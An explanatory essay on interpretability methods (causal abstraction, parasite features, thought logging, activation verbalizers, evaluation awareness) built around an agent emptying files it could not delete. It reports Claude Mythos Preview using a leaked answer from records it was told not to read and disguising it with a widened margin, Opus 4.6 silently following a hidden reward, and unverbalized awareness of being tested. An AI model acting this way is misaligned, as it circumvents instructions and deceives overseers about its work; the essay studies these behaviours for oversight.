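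Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for the standard type of language model before training, if we ignore rounding.

In rough outline, the proof starts from the fact that different inputs always produce different activations. This means there is a map under which each coordinate alone identifies the input, and so fixes the value of any variable an algorithm could compute from that input. A swap then combines coordinates from two inputs, usually giving a combination that no single input produces. We can choose the map so that it converts this combination back into activations that lead the network to the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough suitable activations, because there are infinitely many more of them than there are combinations.

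The map therefore contains the result of every swap in advance, and the network only has to be capable of producing each answer.

Geiger and colleagues give a much smaller example of an odd map that we can check by hand. It uses the puzzle about pairs, which the obvious procedure solves by checking each pair and comparing the results, B₁ and B₂. The circuit in the example instead computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from the four objects. Its output copies D₂ and ignores D₁. The circuit never checks the second pair separately.

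But suppose we define B₁ as D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal. On every input, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so the circuit translates into the obvious procedure. The interventions match too, but they are strange because they rebuild the circuit to fit the story. To set B₁ to 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace the mechanism for D₂ with one that makes D₂ 1 exactly when the last two objects differ.

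### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps in practice, since a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. They trained small networks on the puzzle about pairs, with each object represented by four numbers, until the networks were over 99% accurate. They compared maps that pick out single units, maps that rotate the activations, and non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks.

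With rotations, two accounts of how the network solves the puzzle fitted the first two layers much better than the third. In one, the network checks both pairs before working out the answer, and in the other it checks only the first. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network stores the results of these checks. With the non-linear maps the pattern disappeared, and both accounts fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex maps even reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

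A third account, in which the network first copies the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it couldn't get above 55%. The map guaranteed by the theorem was apparently too complicated to learn. Geiger and colleagues cite this difficulty in their reply, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps, which is true for the third account but not for the other two.

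It is also wrong about the language models. In the indirect object identification task, a sentence names two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

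Only the two larger models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with all four. When the models had random weights, the alignment reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters aligned less well than their random versions. The researchers suggest that training had confined the small models' activations to fewer directions, which made it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

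An algorithm can fit a model that can't do the task because even a random network carries the sentence in its activations, in scrambled form. In these experiments, each swap replaced half of the coordinates in a layer, and the researchers trained the map on a million swaps. This gave the map ample opportunity to learn who gives what to whom. The network only had to turn the altered activations into one of two names.

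These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But when the researchers repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no alignment for one, which they attributed to limited tuning of the map.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, including before that point, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly with the model's own ability. This makes rotations look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores in another way, but if they allow any map, they can fit any algorithm,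 and they have no principled way to choose a limit in between.

### More than one account can be right

Even with strict limits on the map, several algorithms may fit the same network, and a single algorithm can fit different parts of it. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues for both points. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and a high-level model can have more than one alignment map between them. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), exact agreement under interventions is not enough to determine where in the network each variable is.

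Several accounts of the same network can all be true. "The network checks both pairs" is compatible with "the network checks the first pair", because the second account only leaves out a step. Similarly, an agent that registered a missing tool also registered an obstacle. Accounts compete when they disagree about some case, and then an investigator needs a reason to prefer one.

### What each restriction costs

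The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, which include rotations. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks, from arithmetic to game playing, on which researchers have located variables this way. But linear maps can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. In one experiment they describe, small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although there may be cases that researchers haven't looked for.

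*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false accounts. It starts from the absurd rule that a sentence about a man needs a singular verb and a sentence about a woman needs a plural one. A competent model doesn't follow this rule, but it probably has one direction in its activations that distinguishes men from women and another that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect these two directions.

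In a simple version with invented numbers, the activations have two coordinates. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the network doesn't use it to choose the verb. The second determines the verb, which is singular below 0 and plural above it. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). We take the man's sentence as the base and replace its value along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the woman's. The two activations differ by (2, 0), which has a component of 1.41 along the diagonal, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base. This gives (0, 0.5), and the network writes a plural verb. It looks as if the network used the subject's gender to choose the verb, but gender affected the verb only because the map used a direction that mixes the two coordinates.

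Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for the absurd rule in a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, using a map that rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates. Rotations alone did worse, but they prove that under stricter conditions rotations can produce parasite features too.

Unlike the rule about men and women, another of their examples is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one, and a researcher might propose that a language model does too. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the researchers found a map under which changing the "carry" variable changed the answer by ten, as it should. But the model hardly needed the supposed variable to add. When they removed the two directions that the map used, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random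 directions left it at about 99.1%. They could also connect the same carry signal to changes other than ten, which makes no sense as a method of addition.

Another restriction is to prefer simple maps or penalize complex ones. Researchers had a similar argument years earlier about probes, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations, because a powerful enough probe can learn the concept on its own. They proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity but, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues observe, never settled on one. Any decision about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map is therefore arbitrary. The map that produced the parasite features was only slightly more complex than a rotation, so a penalty would probably have to be severe to exclude it, and might then exclude genuine variables as well.

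A third option is to require that the map work on new inputs. Of the restrictions, this one was best at ruling out maps that fit untrained networks. In their main experiments, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences, but the names in them had also appeared in the maps' training data. When they tested on entirely different names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

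However, the researcher has to decide which differences count. Here, new sentences weren't enough, but new names were. The experiment also tested only one algorithm, so it distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, but not one account of the trained network from another. A parasite feature can also pass the test, since the researchers measured both of theirs on inputs held back from training.

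The last restriction concerns what the activations represent. A state that represents a missing tool must change when the tool is removed and stay the same when, say, the wording of the task changes. Requiring only that the missing tool cause the state is not enough, because every coordinate in the theorem's map depends on the whole input, so the missing tool and everything else in the prompt cause each of them.

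The direction that distinguishes men from women meets even this requirement, because gender does cause it to change, but the network doesn't use that direction to choose the verb. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses this information for the task, and the state could misrepresent the thing. Removing the state, as in the addition experiment, tests whether the system uses it. The test isn't conclusive, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

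This restriction has philosophical drawbacks as well as practical ones. Causal abstraction was attractive partly because a researcher could establish an account through interventions alone. Anyone who rejects a map that gives perfect control, on the grounds that its states don't represent the right things, needs a separate theory of representation.

### Judging a map by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. They think a network implements any algorithm that some map connects to it, but that many claims of this kind, though true, explain very little. Although every suitable algorithm fits, they don't think it follows that the choice of algorithm makes no difference.

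If we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to see what we could want beyond the control a map provides. But we usually see a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after further training. The tasks we care about also have vague boundaries.

Suppose we explain how a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by saying that she checks whether each pair matches. We would then expect her to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, if she can tell up from down. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. A map tailored to the shapes and faces would not support that prediction. Geiger and colleagues think that a map is more likely to support predictions if it uses variables native to the way the system works, and that linear maps may be a reasonable first guess at those variables.

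This fits the case of the emptied files quite well. Anthropic worried that training on the episode would teach Claude Mythos Preview to disregard restrictions in general, which is a prediction about further training. An account of the episode that didn't cover other restrictions couldn't help Anthropic decide whether to worry.

One difficulty is that whether an account is good now depends on what someone wants to predict, so two teams with different aims could reasonably prefer different accounts of the same network. Another is that predicting behaviour isn't enough to confirm a claim about particular activations. An account of addition that includes carrying the one correctly predicts the answer to every sum, whether or not the activations a researcher has labelled "carry" affect the model's answer. To check the label, the researcher has to intervene on those activations and see whether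 the model needs them.

### A missing tool or a protected file

An invented example shows how two rival accounts can get the same score and how to separate them. An agent has to delete a file as part of a code change. In some runs, it has no deletion tool and a notice in the file says that the file is protected. The agent usually empties the file in these runs. In the others, it has the tool, the file is unprotected, and it deletes the file.

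One investigator says that the agent noticed the tool was missing and therefore emptied the file. Another says that it emptied the file because it noticed the file was protected. Both propose that the same group of activations carries what the agent noticed. They take a run with the tool and an unprotected file as the base and perform 100 swaps, half using a source run with both obstacles and half using a reworded run with neither. Both accounts predict that the agent will empty the file in the first half and delete it in the second, so if 86 of the swaps turn out this way, both accounts score 86%.

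The accounts tie because the tool is missing exactly when the file is protected, so they predict the same result for every swap. They would tie whatever the network did, even if the agent behaved at random. Neither more swaps of the same kind nor a better map can separate the accounts.

The investigators need runs in which one obstacle is present without the other. They should begin with ordinary runs, without swaps, because these take little effort. If the agent deletes protected files whenever it has the tool, and empties unprotected ones whenever it doesn't, the account about protection is probably wrong. But the agent might empty the file in response to either obstacle, and then its behaviour would not show which one mattered in the runs that had both.

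So the investigators keep the map they already have and use the new runs as sources for 100 more swaps:

| Source run | If it noticed the missing tool | If it noticed the protection | Result: agent empties the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool missing, file protected | empties | empties | 40 of 50 |
| Tool present, file unprotected | deletes | deletes | 4 of 50 |
| Tool missing, file unprotected | empties | deletes | 38 of 50 |
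| Tool present, file protected | deletes | empties | 6 of 50 |

On the 100 new swaps, the account about the missing tool is right 82 times and the account about protection 18 times. If the last two figures had been 38 and 36, the scores would have been 52 and 48. The activations would then probably carry something common to both obstacles, such as "this file can't be deleted", and neither account would describe them correctly.

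The investigators shouldn't train a new map for each account on the new runs and then compare the scores. The agent has read the notice, so its activations probably contain a direction that distinguishes protected files from unprotected ones. A new map could connect that direction, as a parasite feature, to the one that leads the agent to empty files. The account about protection would then score well even if the agent had ignored the notice.

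To rule this out, researchers could take the original runs, which had both obstacles, and remove the direction for each obstacle in turn. If removing the direction for the missing tool makes the agent try to delete the file, while removing the one for protection changes nothing, the agent was holding back because of the missing tool. If neither removal changes anything, either obstacle may be enough on its own, or the network may be compensating for the removal.

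They could also borrow a test that Sutter, Yao and colleagues used to diagnose parasite features. The test sets the activations to many points across the plane of the map's two coordinates and records what the model does at each. For a genuine variable, such as the one that makes a verb agree with a singular or plural subject, ordinary sentences already lie in the region that produces their own verb. For the parasites, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. If the runs with protected files differ from the rest only in a direction that doesn't affect what the agent does, something else explains why it emptied the file.

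In the real case of the emptied files, the investigators would find it harder to separate the rival accounts, because there was no notice. The model may have taken the missing tool for an accident or for a prohibition, and the tool's absence fits both readings. They could add a line to the task saying that a fault had removed the tool, or that the maintainers had removed it on purpose, and compare how often the model empties the files in each version. If it does so equally often, they would know that the reason for the tool's absence makes little difference to this behaviour, but not which reason, if any, the model had assumed in the original run.

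## What it takes to say the system noticed something

If researchers found the activations that change when the deletion tool is missing, and tested them well, they would know that the network carried this information, but not that the system had noticed anything. Similarly, a bank's computers may have a record that a customer has died while the bank keeps sending him letters for months.

### Four states of one fact

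A fact about an agent's situation, such as the absence of a tool, can be in four states:

- It is in the input. The text that the model receives settles the matter, whether or not the network works it out.
- Someone can decode it. A person who sees only the activations can tell whether it holds.
- The model uses it. What the network does next depends on the activations that carry it.
- The model takes it to be the case. It treats the fact as true of its own situation, unlike a premise it is only supposing or a line in a story.

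A model can work out from its list of tools that it has no deletion tool, but only by comparing the list with what the task needs, and it may not do this until it tries to delete something. The input can also contain hints that a conversation is a test without the model combining them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, prefer not to ask a model afterwards whether a conversation was an evaluation, partly because the question may lead it to combine clues that it hadn't combined while answering.

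Researchers usually decode a fact by training a probe on activations from situations where the fact holds and situations where it doesn't. Chalmers describes an experiment on a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Probes could identify the piece on each square from the network's activations. The researchers then changed the activations for a black piece on square e4 into those for a white one, and the network made moves that suited a white piece. If its moves had stayed the same, the piece's color would have been decodable but unused by the network.

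A model can use a statement without taking it to be true. If someone asks a model to suppose it has no deletion tool and say what it would do, its answer depends on that supposition even when the model has the tool.

A less obvious example comes from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. A user asked it to work out a sum with a code tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the answer with an attribution graph. A feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output, but a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed it, because the model had already worked out the sum while reading the question. The tool's output had some influence, and the model may well have noticed that the tool returned 492, but it didn't take 492 to be the correct answer.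 An investigator therefore has to say exactly what the system noticed.

A model can also believe something false, in which case "noticed" is the wrong word. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case the model answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it had settled on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

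Anthropic found better evidence that a model noticed something in another episode. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying feature was active while it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features connected with cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked value and widened the margin of error around it so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

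The answer was in the input, the activations changed when it appeared, and the model's submission depended on it. Widening the margin makes little sense unless the model believed that the value was right and that the way it got the value was suspicious. But most of this evidence comes from the model's actions and written reasoning, which can be read without looking at the activations. It is harder to show that a model noticed something when it writes nothing about it.

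### Looking for beliefs and goals

The 2023 post "High-level interpretability" proposed a top-down approach to studying a system's objectives, and the same approach can extend to beliefs. Its answers are in the terms a worried engineer would use, but if researchers define a goal badly, even a perfect detector will find the wrong thing.

Chalmers uses the term propositional interpretability for the project of explaining a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "there is no deletion tool". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, intending it, supposing it or having some degree of belief (credence) in it.

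He also distinguishes attitudes that are active from those a system has available. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the weights would encode these standing beliefs and the activations would encode the active ones. Noticing is an active attitude. Claude Mythos Preview may have a standing belief that coding agents can usually delete files, but the situational sentence is about a judgement that became active in one run.

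Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's important propositional attitudes over time. His example is a short log for a chess program. It lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. An invented log for the emptied files might read:

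1. Goal: finish the code change.
2. Judgement (credence 0.95): the change requires deleting these files.
3. Judgement (credence 0.9): I have no tool for deleting files.
4. Judgement (credence 0.8): if I empty the files, the change will count as finished.
5. Action: empty the files.

This log breaks the situational sentence into steps, and an engineer could act on it just as easily. If the log also contained the judgement "someone removed the tool on purpose", it would show that the model took the absence for a prohibition. Chalmers suggests an extension, reason logging, which would link an attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and so supply the "therefore" in "noticed something and therefore acted". Another extension, mechanism logging, would record which parts of the network were responsible.

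No log of a system's attitudes could be complete. A system that believes the tool is missing arguably also believes that either the tool is missing or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to active attitudes or to the most significant ones. He also allows a logger to use facts about the system's surroundings, such as the configuration that shows the tool really was missing.

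One of his two reasons for thinking that thought logging is possible is that researchers can find out nearly everything about a neural network's workings. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody could do this with a person, but it is closer to a practical task with an AI system.

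The other reason is that philosophers already have partial theories of what gives a mental state its content. Most of these theories appeal to information or use, two of the conditions that Geiger and colleagues set for representation. These conditions correspond roughly to decoding a fact and showing that the model uses it. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Theories based on information work well for perception, where some cells in the visual system respond to edges at a certain angle, but badly for abstract ideas such as democracy. Theories based on use leave many cases undecided.

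### What existing methods could log

Chalmers reviews four methods, beginning with causal tracing. Researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered correctly, and restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer had a large effect. When the researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

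Editing a fact in a model looks like changing a belief, but the change was fragile. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome didn't answer "The Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance, and it doesn't separate beliefs from goals.

Probes are similarly limited. Each one detects a single proposition, and researchers must train it on examples where they know whether the proposition is true. That is easy for an Othello board but hard for most of what an agent deals with. Chalmers describes an improvement in which researchers trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, these probes could detect "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe for the whole statement, but the names and countries still came from a fixed list.

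Sparse autoencoders are better at finding things nobody thought to look for. One that Anthropic trained on an earlier model had 34 million features, about 100 of them active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. Chalmers thinks they could support a log of active concepts, but he doubts that every proposition could have its own feature. Researchers would therefore also need to know how a system combines concepts into statements. He also warns that a feature may reflect a trait of the model. A feature that is active whenever the model flatters someone doesn't show that the model has the concept of flattery, since people can flatter without thinking about it. Similarly, a feature can track rule-breaking without showing that the model thinks breaking the rule is wrong.

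The last method is to read the chain of thought. It consists of whole statements and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, so it already looks like a thought log. Like Ezell and colleagues, Chalmers worries that the chain may not match the real reasoning, and he adds that it is probably very incomplete. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, a news summary of his paper, concludes that none of the four methods provides the continuous record he wants.

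### Whether there is one right log

Some philosophers would say that the question of what an agent noticed has no answer beyond what best explains its behaviour. In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, assume that it works as designed, or ask what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expect it to act rationally. People use the third way with chess programs when they predict a move from the threat the program must have seen and its goal of winning. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this third way has beliefs in the full sense.

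By Dennett's standard, it is easy to say that the agent knew it had no deletion tool. It had the list of its tools, and it emptied the files, as a sensible agent would if it could not delete them. No one has to find the judgement in the activations. An agent that empties files out of habit would do the same in this run, but an investigator can check for this by giving the agent a deletion tool and seeing whether it still empties files. Dennett's approach fails when what the system takes to be true could differ without changing the behaviour anyone has seen. Chalmers avoids this limit by letting the interpreter use internal mechanisms as well as behaviour.

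Even so, the evidence may support several logs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises this objection to thought logging. The objection starts from the view that a system has whatever attitudes best make sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations can satisfy all the constraints on interpretation. If so, the contents of a log depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand, and there may be no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to recover. The abstract concludes that we must either give up this view or find constraints strict enough to single out one interpretation.

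The problem arises because beliefs and desires explain actions only together. If a woman opens an umbrella, she may think it is raining and want to stay dry, or think it is sunny and want some shade. Similarly, the two readings of the emptied files, accident and prohibition, pair different beliefs with different priorities but explain the same action.

More evidence, such as a look at the sky, often helps. The indeterminacy also affects some lines of the log more than others. Both readings include the judgement that the agent has no deletion tool, so "it noticed that the tool was missing" may be definitely true or false even if "it thought someone had forbidden deletion" is not.

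Another objection is that language models are too unstable to have beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an extreme example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after an instruction containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. But changing the size of the reward greatly changed how often this happened, and they could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

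Chalmers replies that people also give wrong and inconsistent answers. If a model's verdict depends on the wording of the question, he would say that it makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. This instability weakens the claim that the pattern would recur more than it weakens the situational sentence, because a judgement can be active in one run even if the next run would go differently.

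Propositions may also not be the natural unit for describing a network. Suppose one network has stored the fact that either Greg or Maria lives in Italy. Another has stored only that Greg does, and infers that one of them does when asked. A log of beliefs could be identical for both, but the networks will fail differently, because damage to the second network's reasoning could make it lose the conclusion while keeping the fact about Greg. An engineer needs to know the mechanism to predict such failures. Some of a network's representations may also resemble a map more than a sentence, as a mouse's sense of place probably does.

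Chalmers partly agrees. He expects researchers to refine terms such as "belief", and he broadens propositional attitudes to include map-like states and even the states of a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and aims for a target temperature. This also lets him set aside whether AI systems have minds. But if a thermostat can represent the temperature, saying that an agent represented a missing tool claims much less than saying that a nurse noticed a dead scanner. The engineers may need only the weaker claim, which they can act on as long as it predicts what the agent will do.

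### Descriptions in ordinary language

Researchers have since developed a method that comes closer to a thought log than any of the four that Chalmers reviewed. It uses an activation verbalizer, a model that receives another model's activations and describes them in ordinary language. Anthropic used one in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method a month later under the name natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares it with the sparse autoencoder, whose learned directions it replaces with an English description.

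The method uses two further language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt asks it to describe an activation, and the researchers insert the activation itself where a word would normally go. The reconstructor, a copy without the later layers, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

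‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between them. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Researchers report progress as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is perfect.

Simple copies of the model produced nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of texts, written by Claude Opus 4.5 when asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each text ends. This raised the share of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

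The verbalizer's descriptions can contain whole statements that nobody chose in advance. When Claude Mythos Preview came across the leaked answer, the verbalizer described the model's state as "I cannot undo seeing this information". A probe could have produced something comparable only if a researcher had thought of that situation beforehand and trained the probe on examples of it. Even then, the probe would output a number, and the researcher who chose the training examples would be the one describing it as "it noticed".

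The reward is for reconstruction, however, and a description can help with that without being true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on a text about Korean historical records, it falsely claimed that the text mentioned a particular source. They had another model check many of the verbalizer's claims about texts against the texts themselves. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

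They also deleted single claims from the descriptions to measure the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Training may therefore not remove such errors. The wrong Korean source still helps the reconstructor infer that the text concerns Korean history, so it earns some of the reward.

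*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) collects further evidence that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that simple linear probes classified the same activations better. Anurin found that publicly released verbalizers largely summarise the text. A reconstructor trained for one model could use descriptions written for another, though this lost roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from training on reconstruction. If a description of one model's state serves nearly as well for another's, much of it probably concerns the text both models were given.

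*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this worry text inversion, in which a verbalizer rewrites the text being processed. If this happened with the emptied files, a description such as "the agent lacks a deletion tool" might show only that the input said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted the text, but they point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce a much longer text.

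Besides the reconstructed text, the verbalizer itself is a problem because it is a capable language model. It might receive traces of a tool list and a deletion request and infer on its own that a tool is missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain.

The best answer to both worries is a description that contains something absent from the text. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented Oxford study of supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to exploit those flaws. When the model wrote a recipe, the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes mentioned known flaws in the scoring, and some named the study, although the recipe request mentioned neither. But the researchers had built the verbalizer from the same altered model, so the study's name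 could have come from the verbalizer's own training. Auditors can reduce this risk by applying a verbalizer built for the original model to the altered copy, as *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does with models that learned to hint at a secret word.

These errors are a bigger problem for statements about noticing than for summaries. We can check a claim that a text mentions a king by reading the text, but we can't check "the model realises it has no deletion tool" that way. We have to assume that the signs of reliability in checkable claims, such as recurring at several words, also hold for uncheckable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results cover only claims about the text.

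Interventions can provide some of the missing evidence. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the descriptions indicated that the model knew even numbers were rewarded. The researchers edited them to say that even numbers were penalised, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed what the model took the rule to be. The experiment is small and brittle, but it tests a claim that no one could have checked by reading the text.

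### What a model is ready to say

People can usually report what they have noticed. A nurse who notices that the scanner is down can tell a colleague and take it into account when she plans the next round. She may also do things she can't report, such as shifting her grip on a tray. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes brain activity that we can describe, control and reason with from automatic processing that we can't.

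According to global workspace theory, a small set of representations becomes available to the whole brain for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something that works in a similar way.

To find such representations, the researchers built a tool they call the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, and so finds the concepts that the activation is "poised to verbalize". *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by Dehaene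 and Naccache (2026), explains that the representations the lens finds lie in a band of intermediate layers. They wrote the commentary while the research was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

This suggests that we should say a system noticed something only if it can report the information and reason with it, beyond being pushed towards one action. An agent whose activations triggered a habit of emptying files would pass this test only if it could also mention the missing tool or plan around it.

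However, a model that is ready to say "missing tool" might be about to assert that the tool is missing, deny it, or ask whether it is. The lens finds concepts, so Chalmers's distinction between a concept and a judgement applies to it too. Its averages over many contexts also describe what a kind of activation tends to do, but an investigator needs to know what the activation did in one run.

### Noticing a test

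Evaluation awareness, in which a model treats its situation as a test, is the best-studied case of an AI system noticing something it doesn't mention. A system can only notice something that is true, and researchers know for certain whether a conversation is a test. Evaluation awareness also matters in practice because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Anthropic distinguishes verbalized awareness, in which the model writes that it is being tested, from latent awareness, which researchers infer from its activations. Latent awareness is unverbalized when the model doesn't write about it. Anthropic measured unverbalized awareness in Claude Mythos Preview using automated audits, in which another AI system plays the user and other parts of a scenario. After removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the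 last symbol of the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. It then graded the resulting descriptions for signs that the model took the conversation to be a test.

In 83.0% of the turns there was no sign of awareness, verbalized or latent. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unverbalized. Of whole conversations, 71.3% showed no unverbalized awareness. Rates of awareness were particularly high in some scenarios, such as those in which the model faced shutdown or came across evidence of wrongdoing during a harmless task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, so someone who looked only at its behaviour would have had little reason to suspect the awareness.

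For comparison, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its staff using the model for real coding work. Of about 2,700 turns, seven (roughly 0.3%) showed latent awareness and none showed verbalized awareness. If the verbalizer's false alarm rate were the same in the audits, only about one in 25 of the turns it flagged would be a false alarm. But the audits involve much higher stakes than ordinary coding, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. At a rate of 3%, about four in ten of the turns flagged in the audits could be false alarms.

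Anthropic also built a probe by averaging the model's activations on prompts that framed a situation as a test and subtracting the average on prompts that described the same situation without that framing. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgements based on the verbalizer. Two good measures of the same thing should agree more than this, so either both are unreliable or at least one mostly picks up something else, such as how much a conversation resembles texts about testing. Anthropic had more confidence in the conversations that both methods flagged and published four examples.

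In one of them, the model worked as a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. It refused and discussed the real dangers of nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer described the exchange as a "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". The model may have taken the conversation to be a test and decided to treat it seriously anyway. It may also have recognised the type of conversation without concluding anything about its own situation, as a reader can recognise a detective story without thinking about who wrote it. Or the verbalizer, which was trained from an earlier version of the model, may have recognised the type of conversation when the model had not. The probe's agreement makes this last possibility less likely but does little to distinguish the first two.

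Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 with a similar verbalizer but a different way of counting:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Where they applied the verbalizer | 50 random tokens in each transcript | one token in each turn |
| What they counted | transcripts in which any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness | turns with latent or verbalized awareness |
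| Tests | above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Real coding work | 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) | 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) |

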